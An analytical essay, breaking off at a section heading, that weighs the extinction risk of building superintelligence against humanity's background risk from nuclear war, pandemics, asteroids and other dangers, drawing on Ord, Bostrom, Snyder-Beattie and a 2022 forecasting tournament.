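# No zero-risk option: background extinction risk and risk-risk tradeoffs in decisions about advanced AI

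## The argument that every choice about AI carries extinction risk

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it, and nobody can rule out that building it would kill everyone. Some people conclude that the work should stop because no chance of human extinction, however small, is acceptable. Others reply that stopping also carries a risk of extinction, because humanity would still face nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and asteroids, without whatever protection superintelligence might have offered.

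Some people who want to stop AI rely on the zero-risk rule, which holds that an act is wrong if it carries any probability of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't need this rule because they think superintelligence would almost certainly end in disaster. The rule matters for people who put the probability of extinction at one in ten, or one in a thousand, and still object.

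### Terms, and how small risks accumulate

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period. Existential risk includes extinction and any other event that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovered.

The debate involves two kinds of extinction risk. Background risk is the extinction risk humanity faces from all causes other than advanced AI for as long as nobody builds advanced AI. Transition risk is the one-off probability that building superintelligence causes extinction. In a review of earlier work on the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs accumulating background risk against transition risk.

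Background risk accumulates at a hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because humanity can only go extinct once. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates.

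| Hazard rate per year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

The totals in the table assume that the annual hazard stays constant. If it instead starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total never passes 2%, however long humanity waits. If the hazard rises, the total grows faster than in the table.

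Both sides of the dispute rely on this arithmetic. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses it to defend the zero-risk rule. The author argues that people who accept one gamble with extinction because the reasons seem good will find good reasons to accept more, until extinction is nearly certain. Humanity therefore has to draw a line at some point, and the author says it must do so now, because waiting means accepting more gambles first and the same excuse will be available later. The author compares the situation to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the player's chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 83 million.

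The reply applies the same calculation to doing nothing. Risks that nobody chose accumulate just as chosen ones do, and a ban on AI does not stop them. One commenter on the essay adds that success with superintelligence might bring lasting safety and so end the rounds altogether. This has not been shown, but the roulette argument holds only if the rounds continue, so it needs a reason to think this round would be like the others.

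### Two statements of the objection

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gives a popular version of this argument in a video interview, "LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman on AI, Trump and the future of technology". He has a stake in the matter as an early investor in OpenAI and a former member of its board. An informal transcript, which may condense his words, circulates as *The only defense against existential risk is AI*. Hoffman complains that people do not know how to think about existential risk. He argues that humanity already faces pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and asteroids, so people should judge a new technology by whether it makes the whole set of risks better or worse. He would agree that killer robots were a serious problem if they were the only threat, and he grants that AI adds some chance of a superintelligence out of control. But he also thinks that people can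 already make biological weapons capable of collapsing society, that AI might make this easier, and that AI is the only real defence he can see. On balance he expects AI to improve humanity's chances by a lot, though the transcript gives no more precise estimate.

Hoffman's claims in other interviews are consistent with this view, though narrower. In Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, a podcast with the technology critic Aza Raskin, he puts the danger Raskin describes "above zero" and says that what matters is how probable it is and how to navigate from there. When Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, asked him about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, he answered that a possible existential risk was a reason to put more effort into steering. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), he called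 the "slow down" narrative dangerous and described moving fast as part of being safer.

Hoffman is talking about existential risk, but the items on his list are very different. An AI system that stopped a pandemic from killing ten million people would do enormous good but might barely reduce extinction risk, since such a pandemic would leave billions alive. His claim may well be easier to defend for catastrophes in general than for extinction.

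A column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) published after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive objects to how the debate about AI usually starts. Worried people ask how likely AI is to pose an existential risk, and because the answer is obviously not zero, the conversation moves straight to caution. That question leaves out AI's effect on *net* existential risk, which the columnist thinks AI is more likely to lower than to raise.

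Bostrom (2026) makes the academic version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He is responding to, among others, people who think it is irresponsible to expose humanity to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. He writes that the choice is "between different risky trajectories, each exposing us to a different set of hazards", and he compares it to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery rather than to Russian roulette. In his account, the path without superintelligence includes a continuing existential risk, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive, and the deaths of 170,000 people every day.

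Much of his paper's case rests on those daily deaths, which are not extinction risk. Bostrom writes from the standpoint of people alive now and leaves for later work the perspective in which existential risk is the central concern. So his sentence states the objection well, but his calculations do not show that superintelligence would make extinction less likely.

### The objection in five steps

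Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Without advanced AI, humanity's extinction risk is above zero.
2. Advanced AI could lower that risk.
3. So no available option has zero extinction risk.
4. A rule that forbids every available option cannot guide a choice.
5. So people should compare the options by their total extinction risk.

Step 1 is very hard to deny, since the possibility of one large asteroid impact is enough to make it true, but the background risk may be very small. Another comment on *On extinction risk over time and AI* calls the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AI "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future. The most serious alternative the commenter can think of is a biotechnology that is probably many decades away, so a pause in AI of at least that length looks sensible if people use the time to work on safety. If the hazard rate were one in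 a million per year, a century of abstaining from advanced AI would carry a 0.01% risk of extinction. Step 1 would still be true, but it would matter only to someone who thought the transition risk was also tiny.

Step 2 is only the claim that AI *could* help. How much it would help, against which dangers, and which dangers it would make worse are open questions; Hoffman acknowledges that AI may make biological weapons easier to build. Step 3 holds even without step 2, because abstaining leaves the background risk in place and building carries the transition risk that supporters of a ban insist on. Step 2 matters for step 5, where the total risks are compared. If AI could not lower any risk, abstaining would have the lowest total, and the comparison would support the choice the zero-risk side already favors.

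Step 3 also covers more than two options. Slowing down, or building only narrow protective tools, leaves humanity with some background risk in the meantime. Some of these options may not be available, however. Hoffman calls letters demanding a pause "frankly dumb" because the conscientious developers would heed them while the others carried on, leaving people who cared less to shape the technology. If he is right, a pause that everyone observes is not possible, and a pause that only some observe carries a different total risk. Whether he is right is a political question that the five steps do not settle.

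Step 4 defeats the zero-risk rule if the rule forbids every act that leaves some chance of extinction, because no act would then be allowed. But if the rule forbids only *creating* such a chance, people can still follow it by abstaining, even though asteroids remain a risk. The LessWrong author moved toward this narrower rule after a commenter pointed out that AI changes the likelihood of extinction in a world where it was already possible. The author retitled the essay, originally called "Is taking extinction risk reasonable?", and suggested that the right question might be whether *increasing* the probability is reasonable.

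Step 5 is the largest inference in the argument, because showing that one rule fails does not show that a particular other rule is correct. Someone could give up the zero-risk rule and still hold that a danger a company imposes on everyone is morally worse than an equal danger from nature. Or they could judge an act by the risk it creates and give it no credit for risks it removes elsewhere. Even people who accept the comparison need to say what situation they are comparing AI with. Governments have faced a version of this problem for decades with nuclear deterrence, where they accept some chance of catastrophe in the hope of preventing a likelier one.

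### Risk-risk tradeoffs

Step 5 does have respectable precedents in health and environmental regulation. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases in which campaigns against one danger had produced another. A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which reducing one risk increases another. Graham and Wiener call the danger a policy aims to reduce the "target risk" and the danger it introduces the "countervailing risk".

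The comparison can come out either way. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, describes its chapter on drinking water, in which using less chlorine would reduce cancer, but the extra waterborne disease would probably far outweigh the gain. In the chapter on fish, the cancer risk from toxins is tiny compared with the reduction in heart disease, so people should mostly keep eating fish.

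The closest parallel to the AI argument is a ban on asbestos. Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, notes that a ban would prevent cancers but might also take away the ideal lining for car brakes, and so cause road deaths. This is an example of forgone protection, the safety against other dangers that people lose when they do without a protective technology. Critics of the zero-risk rule think a ban on superintelligence would also take away protection against other dangers.

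The AI case is simpler than the regulators' cases in one respect. Graham and Wiener classify tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. Cancer and cholera are different harms, so weighing them takes some judgment about how bad each one is. Extinction by AI and extinction by pandemic have the same outcome and the same victims, so their probabilities can be compared directly. This is a large part of why comparing totals is appealing.

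Wiener also gives warnings that apply well to AI. He lists examples to show how common countervailing risks are, but he doesn't vouch for each one and has no doubt that people exaggerate some of them. He also insists that only the added risk counts. Workers who clean up toxic sites risk injury, but they would have run some risk in another job, so the clean-up is responsible only for the difference. Likewise, abstaining from AI is responsible only for the part of the background risk that AI would have removed. Some danger from war and disease would presumably remain in a world with superintelligence.

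Comparing risks does not commit anyone to accepting a technology as it stands. By the official figures Wiener cites, driver-side airbags in American cars had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. A rule against any device that might kill would have banned both. But regulators could also weaken the airbags, which would save some children but lead to the deaths of some adults, or wait for a "smart" airbag that was safer for both groups. Wiener calls the last kind of option "risk-superior". He rejects both zero tolerance of side effects and ignoring them.

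According to Esty, environmentalists in the 1990s saw some proposals for risk analysis as an indirect route to deregulation, and he concedes that some members of Congress were using it that way. He thought environmentalists should respond by doing the analysis themselves. Hoffman's investments in AI companies may raise a similar suspicion, which is a fair reason to ask for his numbers.

### Why comparing risks is not yet a case for building

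The five steps conclude that we should compare total risks, which is a much weaker claim than that we should build AI. As a made-up example, suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so that a century of abstaining carries a 9.5% risk, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, halves the hazard from then on. Building now is then safer than abstaining if the transition risk is 1%, for a total of 5.8% over the century, but riskier if the transition risk is 10%, for a total of 14.4%. The break-even transition risk is about 4.9%, or about 0.5% if the background hazard is ten times smaller.

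The choice also depends on the length of time considered. With the transition risk still at 10% and the background hazard at 0.1% a year, building gives better odds of survival than abstaining after roughly 210 years, because the benefit of halving the hazard accumulates. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still choose differently if one cares mainly about this century and the other about the next thousand years.

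In a third option, humanity waits twenty years, and safety research in that time cuts the transition risk from 10% to 2%. The total risk over the century, including the twenty years of waiting, is then about 7.7%, which is lower than the risk from either abstaining or building at once. All these numbers are invented, but the method is the one the objection recommends, and depending on the inputs it can favor building now, building later or not building.

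A comparison of extinction probabilities also leaves out every other outcome. The LessWrong author thinks that preventing a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, could justify taking a risk.

The same author makes an exception for the case the objection describes. If AI convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction, people may go on building it despite its own risks. The author suspects that this is a long way off but thinks it worth looking into. This defender of the zero-risk rule has therefore accepted step 5, and the remaining disagreement with Hoffman is mostly about the numbers.

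## How likely extinction is without advanced AI

The objection's first step is that humanity could die out even without advanced AI, which matters more if the background risk is large. There is good evidence that the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers is tiny. Estimates of the risk from human-made dangers are mostly expert guesses, which differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

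### What humanity's survival so far rules out

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the total extinction rate from all natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. This approach covers hazards that scientists have not discovered, which adding up the probabilities of known hazards would miss.

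If natural causes of extinction have a constant hazard rate of μ per year, the probability that humanity survives t years is e^(−μt). For small rates, this is almost the same as the (1 − h)^T used earlier. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^(−200), or about 1 in 10^87. Humans are still here, so the natural rate can't plausibly be that high.

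The upper bound on the natural extinction rate depends on how improbable a run of survival we are willing to believe in. If that probability is L, solving e^(−μt) = L gives a bound of μ = ln(1/L) / t, where μ is the annual extinction rate and t is the roughly 200,000 years humanity has survived. If L is one in ten, the bound is 2.3 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. If L is one in a million, it is about 1 in 14,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors treat natural rates above 1 in 14,000 as almost impossible and rates above 1 in 87,000 as unlikely.

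A longer record gives a tighter bound. Fossils from Morocco that may belong to early *Homo sapiens* are about 315,000 years old, which lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 137,000 per year. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and if modern humans share its natural extinction rate, the bound falls to 1 in 870,000. That limits the risk to roughly 0.01% per century, compared with 0.1% for the 200,000-year record.

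These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. The one-in-ten threshold means that humanity would be ten times less likely to have survived at a rate equal to the bound than at a rate near zero. It does not mean there is a 10% chance that the true rate is higher than the bound.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, anyone who dates fossils will find that their own species has a long history of survival, however dangerous that history was, because species that died out early never developed science.

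Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by adding a second event, when humans become able to study their own past. They then work out which track records people should expect to see, given that this event came before extinction. The bias is small if the event occurs at random, at a constant rate. Even if that rate is so low that the event would normally take billions of years, the one-in-ten bound only loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

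The bias stays small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science are those that do so quickly. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science normally took a million years to develop. The rare species that survived to develop science would typically have existed for about 1,000 years, whereas humans have existed for 200,000.

This reply fails if science needs a fixed amount of time, say 195,000 years, because then there can be no early observers. The three researchers find a fixed timetable implausible. If extinction came every 10,000 years on average, the odds of lasting 200,000 years would be worse than 1 in 200 million. Someone who accepts that much luck can hardly insist that science could never have arrived early by luck. The archaeological record also suggests that the timetable wasn't fixed. Art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa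 as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Evidence that doesn't depend on human survival also suggests that background extinction risk is low. The median species in the human family tree lasted about 620,000 years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Volcanoes complicate this evidence, since one estimate is that very large eruptions happen every 17,000 years. But the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, did not clearly bring humans close to extinction, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

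The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. The same calculation for the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons gives a ceiling of 2.8% a year, the risk at which humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. At that rate, humanity would have a 94% chance of dying out within a century, so having survived the nuclear age so far rules out almost no estimate of the current risk.

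Some natural dangers have also changed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a literature review, cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the bound does not account for how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. For example, a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors accept this, but point out that if the risk from a natural danger is now more than twice their bound, most of that risk must come from modern conditions, which would make it effectively human-caused.

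### Ord's estimates and his later revisions

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the three researchers who derived the bound, estimated the probability that each major danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the hundred years to 2120. Aird (2020), a database of such estimates, includes most of them. Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, so Ord's figures for extinction alone would be lower.

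Ord put the total risk at one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers one in 30 each, and a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology one in 50. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at one in 1,000 each, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes at one in 10,000 each, and asteroids and comets at one in a million.

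If the causes are independent, Ord's non-AI risks add up to about 9%. Natural dangers, including natural pandemics, make up less than one part in 400 of that. Nearly all of it comes from engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories. The catch-all categories, which cover unforeseen and very speculative dangers, account for well over half of the total. This makes his estimate hard to check, though not necessarily wrong, since nobody in 1920 would have listed nuclear war.

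Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird finds this surprisingly confident and thinks that uncertainty of orders of magnitude may be appropriate even after years of research. The database supports Aird's view, as it includes a reply to Ord in which James Fodor put extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over the century, more than 10,000 times below Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. Fodor asks readers not to take his numbers very seriously either, and offers them mainly to show how far he disagrees with Ord.

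In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said whether several risks had risen or fallen. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded his original estimates so coarsely that no risk had shifted enough to change them.

- Climate risk was down. Emissions were well below the worst-case path, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
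- Nuclear risk was up, because of the war in Ukraine, a likely new arms race and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. The last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026.
- Pandemic risk was mixed. Vaccine development had become much faster, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky laboratory research continued.

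### The forecasting tournament

While Ord's estimates are one person's, the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 80 were experts in various fields. Participants made forecasts alone, then shared, debated and revised them in teams. They could earn money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

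The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Extinction therefore included some outcomes from which humanity might recover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 from all causes, including AI, a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%.

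The superforecasters' median probability of nuclear extinction by 2100 was 0.074%. The median among nuclear specialists, only 13 of whom answered, was 0.55%. The organisers asked about extinction by pathogens in a separate survey because they feared that including it in the main tournament would spread dangerous information. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 0.01% and the experts' was 1%. Superforecasters gave natural disasters other than disease a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, so their figure for natural extinction should be even lower.

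Even the ranking of these dangers is disputed. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, found that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of argument. The forecasts date from 2022.

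There are two reasons to be cautious about the medians. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes extinction risk unusually seriously. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more worried than those who left.

The wording of a question can also change people's estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their extinction estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees thinks the tournament's participants were less prone to this because they were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on them, and a much smaller effect would still exceed the difference between 0.074% and 0.55%.

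### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is far more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone. The superforecasters estimated a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe on that scale by 2100, about 54 times their estimate for nuclear extinction. The nuclear specialists estimated 8%, about 15 times theirs. The specialists' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but about seven times theirs for extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups disagree more about the aftermath of a nuclear war than about whether one will happen.

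Estimates of the probability of nuclear war depend on which past events forecasters count. Most forecasters took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, since neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which had occurred once or twice in 77 years, depending on how they are counted. This choice can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters who gave weight to near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, tended to give higher estimates.

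A nuclear war could cause extinction mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one modelling team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, and one between India and Pakistan over two billion. Another team expects much less soot and milder effects. No one can test either model, and some of the tournament's forecasters suspected that arms control campaigners favour the alarming models.

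Even a nuclear war that killed five billion people would leave roughly three billion alive. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody has much reason to bomb isolated Pacific islands. Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to human extinction, though he adds that arsenals will probably grow. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but they think it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with later threats.

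Even a small chance of extinction per nuclear war would make nuclear weapons a greater extinction risk than all natural dangers combined. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the nuclear extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious upper bound on natural extinction risk in a year. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were a guess made in an exceptional year.

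### Pandemics and mirror life

Natural pandemics have killed enormous numbers of people without coming close to killing everyone. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed about 90% of the people living there, the worst case on record. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to reach almost everybody and kill or sterilise almost everybody it reached.

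Someone designing a pathogen could try to combine traits that rarely evolve together. Researchers worry about a "stealth" pathogen, which would spread through most of humanity before anyone fell ill, and a "wildfire" pathogen, which would spread so fast that food, water and policing broke down. Both scenarios describe the collapse of civilization, which again falls short of extinction. Few people would want to cause either, though Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, also tried to turn anthrax into a weapon.

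The superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 0.8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, 80 times the chance they gave it of causing extinction. *The extinction tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the usual explanation for such a gap, which is that even the worst pandemic might miss a remote island or an isolated Amazonian tribe. It suggests that forecasters rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because an AI, unlike a virus, could hunt down survivors.

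Mirror life might weaken the argument from remoteness. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, because the bacteria would probably evade both natural predators and the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

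If they are right, mirror bacteria could spread through wildlife and crops without human travellers, and living far from other people would offer less protection. That is a more credible route to extinction than an ordinary pandemic. But nobody has made such organisms, and the warning came with no agreed probability. Ord's original figures and the tournament both predate the warning.

### How far apart the estimates are

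The table lists the main figures alongside three older or more sceptical estimates from Aird's database. The first comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the second from Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong in 2015, and the third from Fodor. The combined figure for Ord is calculated from his separate estimates.

| Source | Date | Cause and outcome | Period | Figure | Method |
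|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 2019 | All natural causes, extinction | Per century | Probably below 0.01% to 0.1% | Length of survival so far |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Nuclear wars, extinction | To 2100 | 1% | Survey median |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Engineered pandemic, extinction | To 2100 | 2% | Survey median |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Nuclear war, extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 0.005% | Researchers' estimate |
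| Fodor | 2020 | Engineered pandemics, extinction | 100 years | 0.0002% | Personal estimate |
| Ord | 2020 | Nuclear war, existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.1% | Personal estimate |
| Ord | 2020 | Engineered pandemics, existential catastrophe | 100 years | 3.3% | Personal estimate |
| Ord | 2020 | Everything except AI, existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 9% | Combined from his estimates |
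| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Nuclear weapons, extinction | To 2100 | 0.074% (superforecasters), 0.55% (experts) | Tournament medians |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Engineered pathogens, extinction | To 2100 | 0.01% (superforecasters), 1% (experts) | Separate survey medians |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | All causes including AI, extinction | To 2100 | 1% (superforecasters), 6% (experts) | Tournament medians |

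People who estimate both kinds of risk nearly always put human-made danger well above natural danger, but they disagree about the non-AI total. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to less than 0.1%, while Ord's non-AI total is about 9%. The gap exists partly because Ord also counts outcomes other than extinction and includes dangers the tournament did not ask about separately.

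The superforecasters may also see more non-AI risk than those two items suggest. They put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and from any cause at 1%, which leaves about 0.6% for other causes. Medians from different questions need not add up, so 0.1% and 0.6% are both rough estimates of what they believe.

In the previous section's made-up example, the break-even transition risk would be about 4.5% with Ord's background risk of 9% a century, but only about 0.05% with a background risk of 0.1%. The size of the background risk also affects how long it is safe to wait.

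### What belongs in a total "without AI"

The experts' 6% total from the tournament includes extinction caused by AI. Using it as the risk of abstaining from AI would therefore count the risk of building AI as a reason to build it.

Subtracting the line marked "AI" does not entirely fix this. Ord and the tournament's forecasters were estimating risks in the future they expected, and many of them expected AI to keep advancing. If a terrorist used an advanced AI system to design a pathogen, the deaths would be counted under engineered pandemics, and if military AI led to a nuclear war between two governments, they would be counted under nuclear war. Neither event would happen in a world that never built such systems. Ord lists language models among the things that could make bioterrorism easier.

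The argument depends on the risk of extinction if nobody builds advanced AI, but none of the table's estimates for human-made dangers is conditional on that. The risk could be lower than the published estimates, because it excludes attacks and wars that depend on advanced AI. It could also be higher, if the forecasters were counting on AI to provide vaccines or other defences. The background risk does include the help that existing AI systems give to someone building a weapon, because criminals could go on using those systems even if development stopped tomorrow.

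## What advanced AI might protect against, and which dangers it increases

Step 2 of the objection was that advanced AI could lower humanity's other extinction risks. Whether it could depends on the danger. For some dangers, the useful protection is a telescope or a food store, and for others, AI that helps defenders could also help attackers.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research organisation Forethought calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but it thinks some uses of AI would reduce that risk. These include forecasting systems, tools that help rival governments reach and keep agreements, and systems that monitor for new pathogens. Most of these are far less capable than superintelligence would be, so people could forgo superintelligence and still build them.

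### Asteroids, and the danger of being able to move them

Protecting Earth from asteroids doesn't require advanced AI. Astronomers find large asteroids and calculate their orbits to see whether any will hit Earth, and a spacecraft could push a threatening one off course. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* notes that astronomers have tracked the vast majority of asteroids and that NASA successfully tested deflection in 2022. AI might speed up parts of this work, but it could remove very little risk, since Ord put the danger from asteroids and comets at one in a million per century.

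Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that defending Earth against asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. They put the chance of an impact that would wreck global civilization in the next century at about one in 5,000. The most widely discussed defence was to push the asteroid off course with a series of nuclear explosions. Anyone able to do this could also steer a harmless asteroid towards Earth.

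Only about one of the 100 or so large asteroids then known would pass close enough each century for someone to turn it into a weapon. Diverting the best candidate, 1991 OA, to hit the Earth would take only about 60 megatons of explosions during its approach in 2070. But Sagan and Ostro thought about 2,000 such asteroids existed. They thought that once astronomers had catalogued nearly all of them, which would also make defence possible, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it into the Earth.

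A risk of one in 5,000 per century is about one in 500,000 per year. Deflection that stopped every natural impact would still do more harm than good if it created a larger yearly chance that a government, a cult or a careless technician would cause one. Sagan and Ostro could not estimate that chance, but they thought it was probably much higher than the natural risk. They noted that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to survive, so the fear of ruining one's own country will not deter everyone.

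Sagan and Ostro recommended finding the asteroids first and developing deflection technology only if one was on a collision course. The warning would probably come decades ahead, so waiting would do almost no harm, and later technology would be cheaper and safer. Long-period comets are an exception because they might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them was unaffordable and would bring unacceptable risks.

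Founders Pledge thinks they overstated the danger. Steering an asteroid into a small target is harder than making it miss Earth, and other countries could see it coming and deflect it. Contagious biological weapons would also be a much cheaper way to kill on that scale. These are good reasons to think misuse is unlikely, but the risk of a natural impact is tiny too. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but says it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

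The asteroid case therefore shows that a real protection can leave people less safe, but not that waiting is always low-risk. Sagan and Ostro could recommend delay because a dangerous asteroid would probably be visible for decades, whereas an engineered pathogen might spread before anyone knew it existed.

### Supervolcanoes and nuclear war

A supervolcano would threaten people far from the eruption mainly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. AI might improve forecasts of eruptions and, more speculatively, a superintelligence might find a way to prevent them. Governments don't need AI to start storing food and preparing to grow it with less sunlight. These preparations would also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

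AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war in more direct ways. Forethought suggests that automated negotiators could look for agreements that human diplomats miss, and could process each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. AI systems could also serve as arms inspectors. Governments sometimes refuse inspections because the inspectors might learn too much, so a system that both sides trusted not to leak could make some treaties possible. AI advisers might also help leaders understand a fast-moving crisis in time to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

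Much of this might need only somewhat better versions of existing systems. Trust is harder to achieve, because a government that suspects its rival of tampering with an AI inspector will not admit the inspector, however intelligent it is. Diplomats have also negotiated and verified arms treaties without AI, and those methods would still be available if AI were not used.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing it could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country locate its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or disable its communications, the rival might fire its weapons early for fear of losing them. Countries might also hand more of their warning and response systems to AI to save time, leaving people less chance to catch an error. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence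 could attack to prevent that. Forethought adds that AI tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats.

These arguments are based on how deterrence works, and nobody can reliably quantify either the help or the harm. An assessment should include both the treaties AI might verify and the missiles it might find. The balance also depends on who has the AI. It would be stabilising if both sides used it for inspections, but not if only one side could use it to detect submarines.

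### Defences against pandemics

The case for AI as protection is stronger for pandemics, because AI is advancing quickly in biology and engineered pathogens make up a large part of Ord's estimate of background risk. AI would not need to be superintelligent to help. Forethought proposes screening systems that would stop malicious people from synthesising new pandemic viruses, and surveillance that would detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. AI could also make contact tracing more precise by advising each person about their own exposure.

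Some of the best defences against pandemics hardly need AI. A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an online essay, recommends filtering indoor air and monitoring sewage for new pathogens. The commenter says governments mostly failed to make such investments after COVID-19, and thinks the United States is now worse prepared than before. If the obstacles are politics and money, more advanced AI will not necessarily remove them.

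More capable AI would matter most against a pathogen that got past these defences. An AI that could design and test a treatment within days might save people who would otherwise be treated too late, although someone would still have to manufacture and distribute it. Mirror bacteria would be harder to defend against, since people would have to protect crops and wildlife as well as themselves. A superintelligence could perhaps provide that protection, or it could prevent the attack by shutting down dangerous research everywhere.

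### Why biological risk might rise before it falls

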